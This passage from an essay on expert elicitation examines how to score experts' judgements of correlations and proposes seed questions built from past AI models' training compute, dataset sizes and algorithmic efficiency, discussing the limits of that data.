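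A study of rainfall at two Dutch sites shows that the score can be high even when the experts' estimate is far off. Eight experts judged how closely the amount of rain is related to its duration. In one set of results in the 2018 chapter by Werner and colleagues, the experts' equally weighted rank correlation was 0.26 and the true one was 0.62, but the score was 0.81. An answer of zero would have scored about 0.73.

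(The review and the chapter both print a formula that averages the two determinants instead of the two matrices. That version would give an answer of −0.5 a perfect score when the truth is 0.5. The scores in the chapter fit the formula above.)

Very different beliefs can produce correlation matrices with the same determinant, so the earlier idea of comparing only determinants can miss an expert's errors. In *Measuring Experts' performance in assessing dependence*, Morales Nápoles gives an example with true correlations of 0.91, 0.52 and 0.80. An expert who answers −0.91, −0.91 and 0.73 gets the same determinant, 0.023, although two of the three signs are wrong.

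The normal version of the score uses only correlations, so it misses links that appear only when growth is very fast. The Hellinger distance can also compare copulas of other shapes, but then the analyst has to know the correct shape.

The score also assumes that the correct correlations are known. Morales-Nápoles and colleagues knew them in the air-pollution experiment because they had generated the data themselves. They could therefore compare an expert's error with the typical error of a correlation matrix estimated from a sample. Their best participant came as close to the correct correlations as a typical estimate, even one from a sample of 300.

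With real AI data, the analyst would know only the sample correlation. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 but 12 pairs happen to give 0.27, which is one standard error lower. An expert who correctly answered 0.5 and one who answered zero would both score 0.90.

### Seed questions about dependence

A seed question about dependence asks for a relationship that the analyst can calculate but the expert hasn't seen, such as the correlation between two quantities in an unpublished dataset. A working group of the European research programme COST says that a "seed" correlation matrix is needed and that this kind of check on experts is very much lacking.

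Seed questions on single quantities can't replace a test of dependence. Forecasters A and B had the same marginal distributions but different joint ones, so they would get the same score on any number of such questions. In both the rainfall study and the air-pollution experiment, the experts who did best on single quantities were not the best at judging dependence.

Skill may not even carry over between two questions about the same relationship. The rainfall experts answered some questions about values above the median and others about values above the 95th percentile. For Rotterdam, the rank correlation between their scores on the two types of question was only about 0.2. Eight experts are too few to measure this correlation well, but an analyst who cares about very early AI should include seed questions about extremes.

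Seed questions about single quantities can also be a misleading test of an expert's marginal distributions if the quantities share a cause. An unexpected investment boom would push spending, chip output and dataset sizes above most forecasters' medians together, so even a well-calibrated expert would score badly. In Calleo's simulations, the standard calibration test rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%.

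### A test with past AI models

An analyst could build dependence seeds from the history of AI itself:

1. Collect training compute, dataset size and measured efficiency for many models, and calculate how each changed between successive models from the same developer. Levels would not do, because anything that rises steadily is correlated with time.
2. Convert each change to its percentile among all the changes, which gives every participant the same marginal distributions.
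3. Recruit specialists in compute, data and algorithms, along with generalists who have good forecasting records. Ask them all about all three pairs of inputs, without showing them the data.
4. Assign them at random to two or three designs, such as a direct correlation, the chance that two changes fall on the same side of their medians, and questions that condition on investment.
5. Convert each person's answers to a normal copula and calculate the average logarithmic score across the changes.

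The analyst should compare these scores with those earned by assuming independence and by giving a constant answer, such as 0.5 for every pair. Business students judging share returns barely beat a well-chosen constant, so beating independence alone would not show that specialists can tell one link from another.

Testing against past data avoids the problem of conditions that never occur, because compute grew faster than its median in half of the cases by definition. But specialists remember well-known models, so the analyst could instead record everyone's answers now and score them on models that developers release over the next two years.

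Recruiting more people would help to compare specialists with generalists but would not make the estimate of the true correlation more precise. If specialists' estimates averaged 0.5 and generalists' averaged 0.25, and 12 observed changes gave a correlation of 0.4 with a standard error of about 0.25, the analyst could not tell which group was closer to the true correlation.

The test measures how inputs vary between models, which is slightly different from what forecasters need, because a forecast for 2030 concerns how far the whole field will move. The analyst could instead use changes over time at the frontier, but half-yearly changes from 2020 to 2026 would give only 12 data points.

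### How much data is there?

Ho and colleagues estimate the capabilities of 179 models, which is roughly the most a test could use. A model is usable only if its compute and dataset size are also known, and frontier developers often keep these private. The researchers also exclude distilled models, which learn partly from another model's output, because their training compute understates what went into them. Models of different sizes trained with one recipe can't show how efficiency varies, since they all use the same algorithms. The analyst would have to count the remaining models before recruiting experts.

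Even a fairly large set of changes could provide much less information than its size suggests, because changes from the same developer may be correlated. If 60 changes remained, in groups of four from the same developer with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they would provide about as much information as 24 independent changes.

The efficiency figures are a bigger obstacle, because they depend on the estimated slope between compute and capability. Ho and colleagues use a slope of 0.168, the average of estimates from three Llama families (0.18, 0.20 and 0.12), each with only four models.

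An error in the slope could make a panel that correctly put the correlation at zero look badly wrong in either direction. Suppose compute and efficiency are independent across models, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The measured correlation will be about 0.30 if the true slope is 0.20, and about −0.62 if it is 0.12.

Errors in compute estimates have a similar effect. An outsider who overestimates a model's compute will underestimate its efficiency by the same factor. Suppose changes in compute and efficiency both have a standard deviation of 0.5 OOMs and a true correlation of 0.5, and the estimated change in compute is typically off by 0.3 OOMs, a factor of two. The measured correlation then drops to 0.10.

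An analyst can reduce this problem by recalculating everyone's scores with each plausible slope and level of error, and trusting only the rankings that stay the same throughout. Efficiency measurements from controlled experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues would be better, but these experiments are expensive and mostly cover small models.

The relationship may also have changed during the period, for example when reasoning models spread. Splitting 12 half-yearly changes into two groups of six gives each correlation a standard error of about 0.34, and the difference between them a standard error of about 0.47, so the analyst could miss a change from 0.7 to zero. Even a panel that had learned the old relationship perfectly might be wrong about 2030.

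The link between compute and dataset size is easier to test, because neither figure depends on an efficiency estimate and many developers of open models publish both. An analyst could start with seed questions about that link, then add others about industries with longer records, such as how research spending and productivity have moved together across manufacturing sectors. Good answers would be some evidence that an expert can judge dependence, but would not show that she knows how compute affects algorithmic progress.
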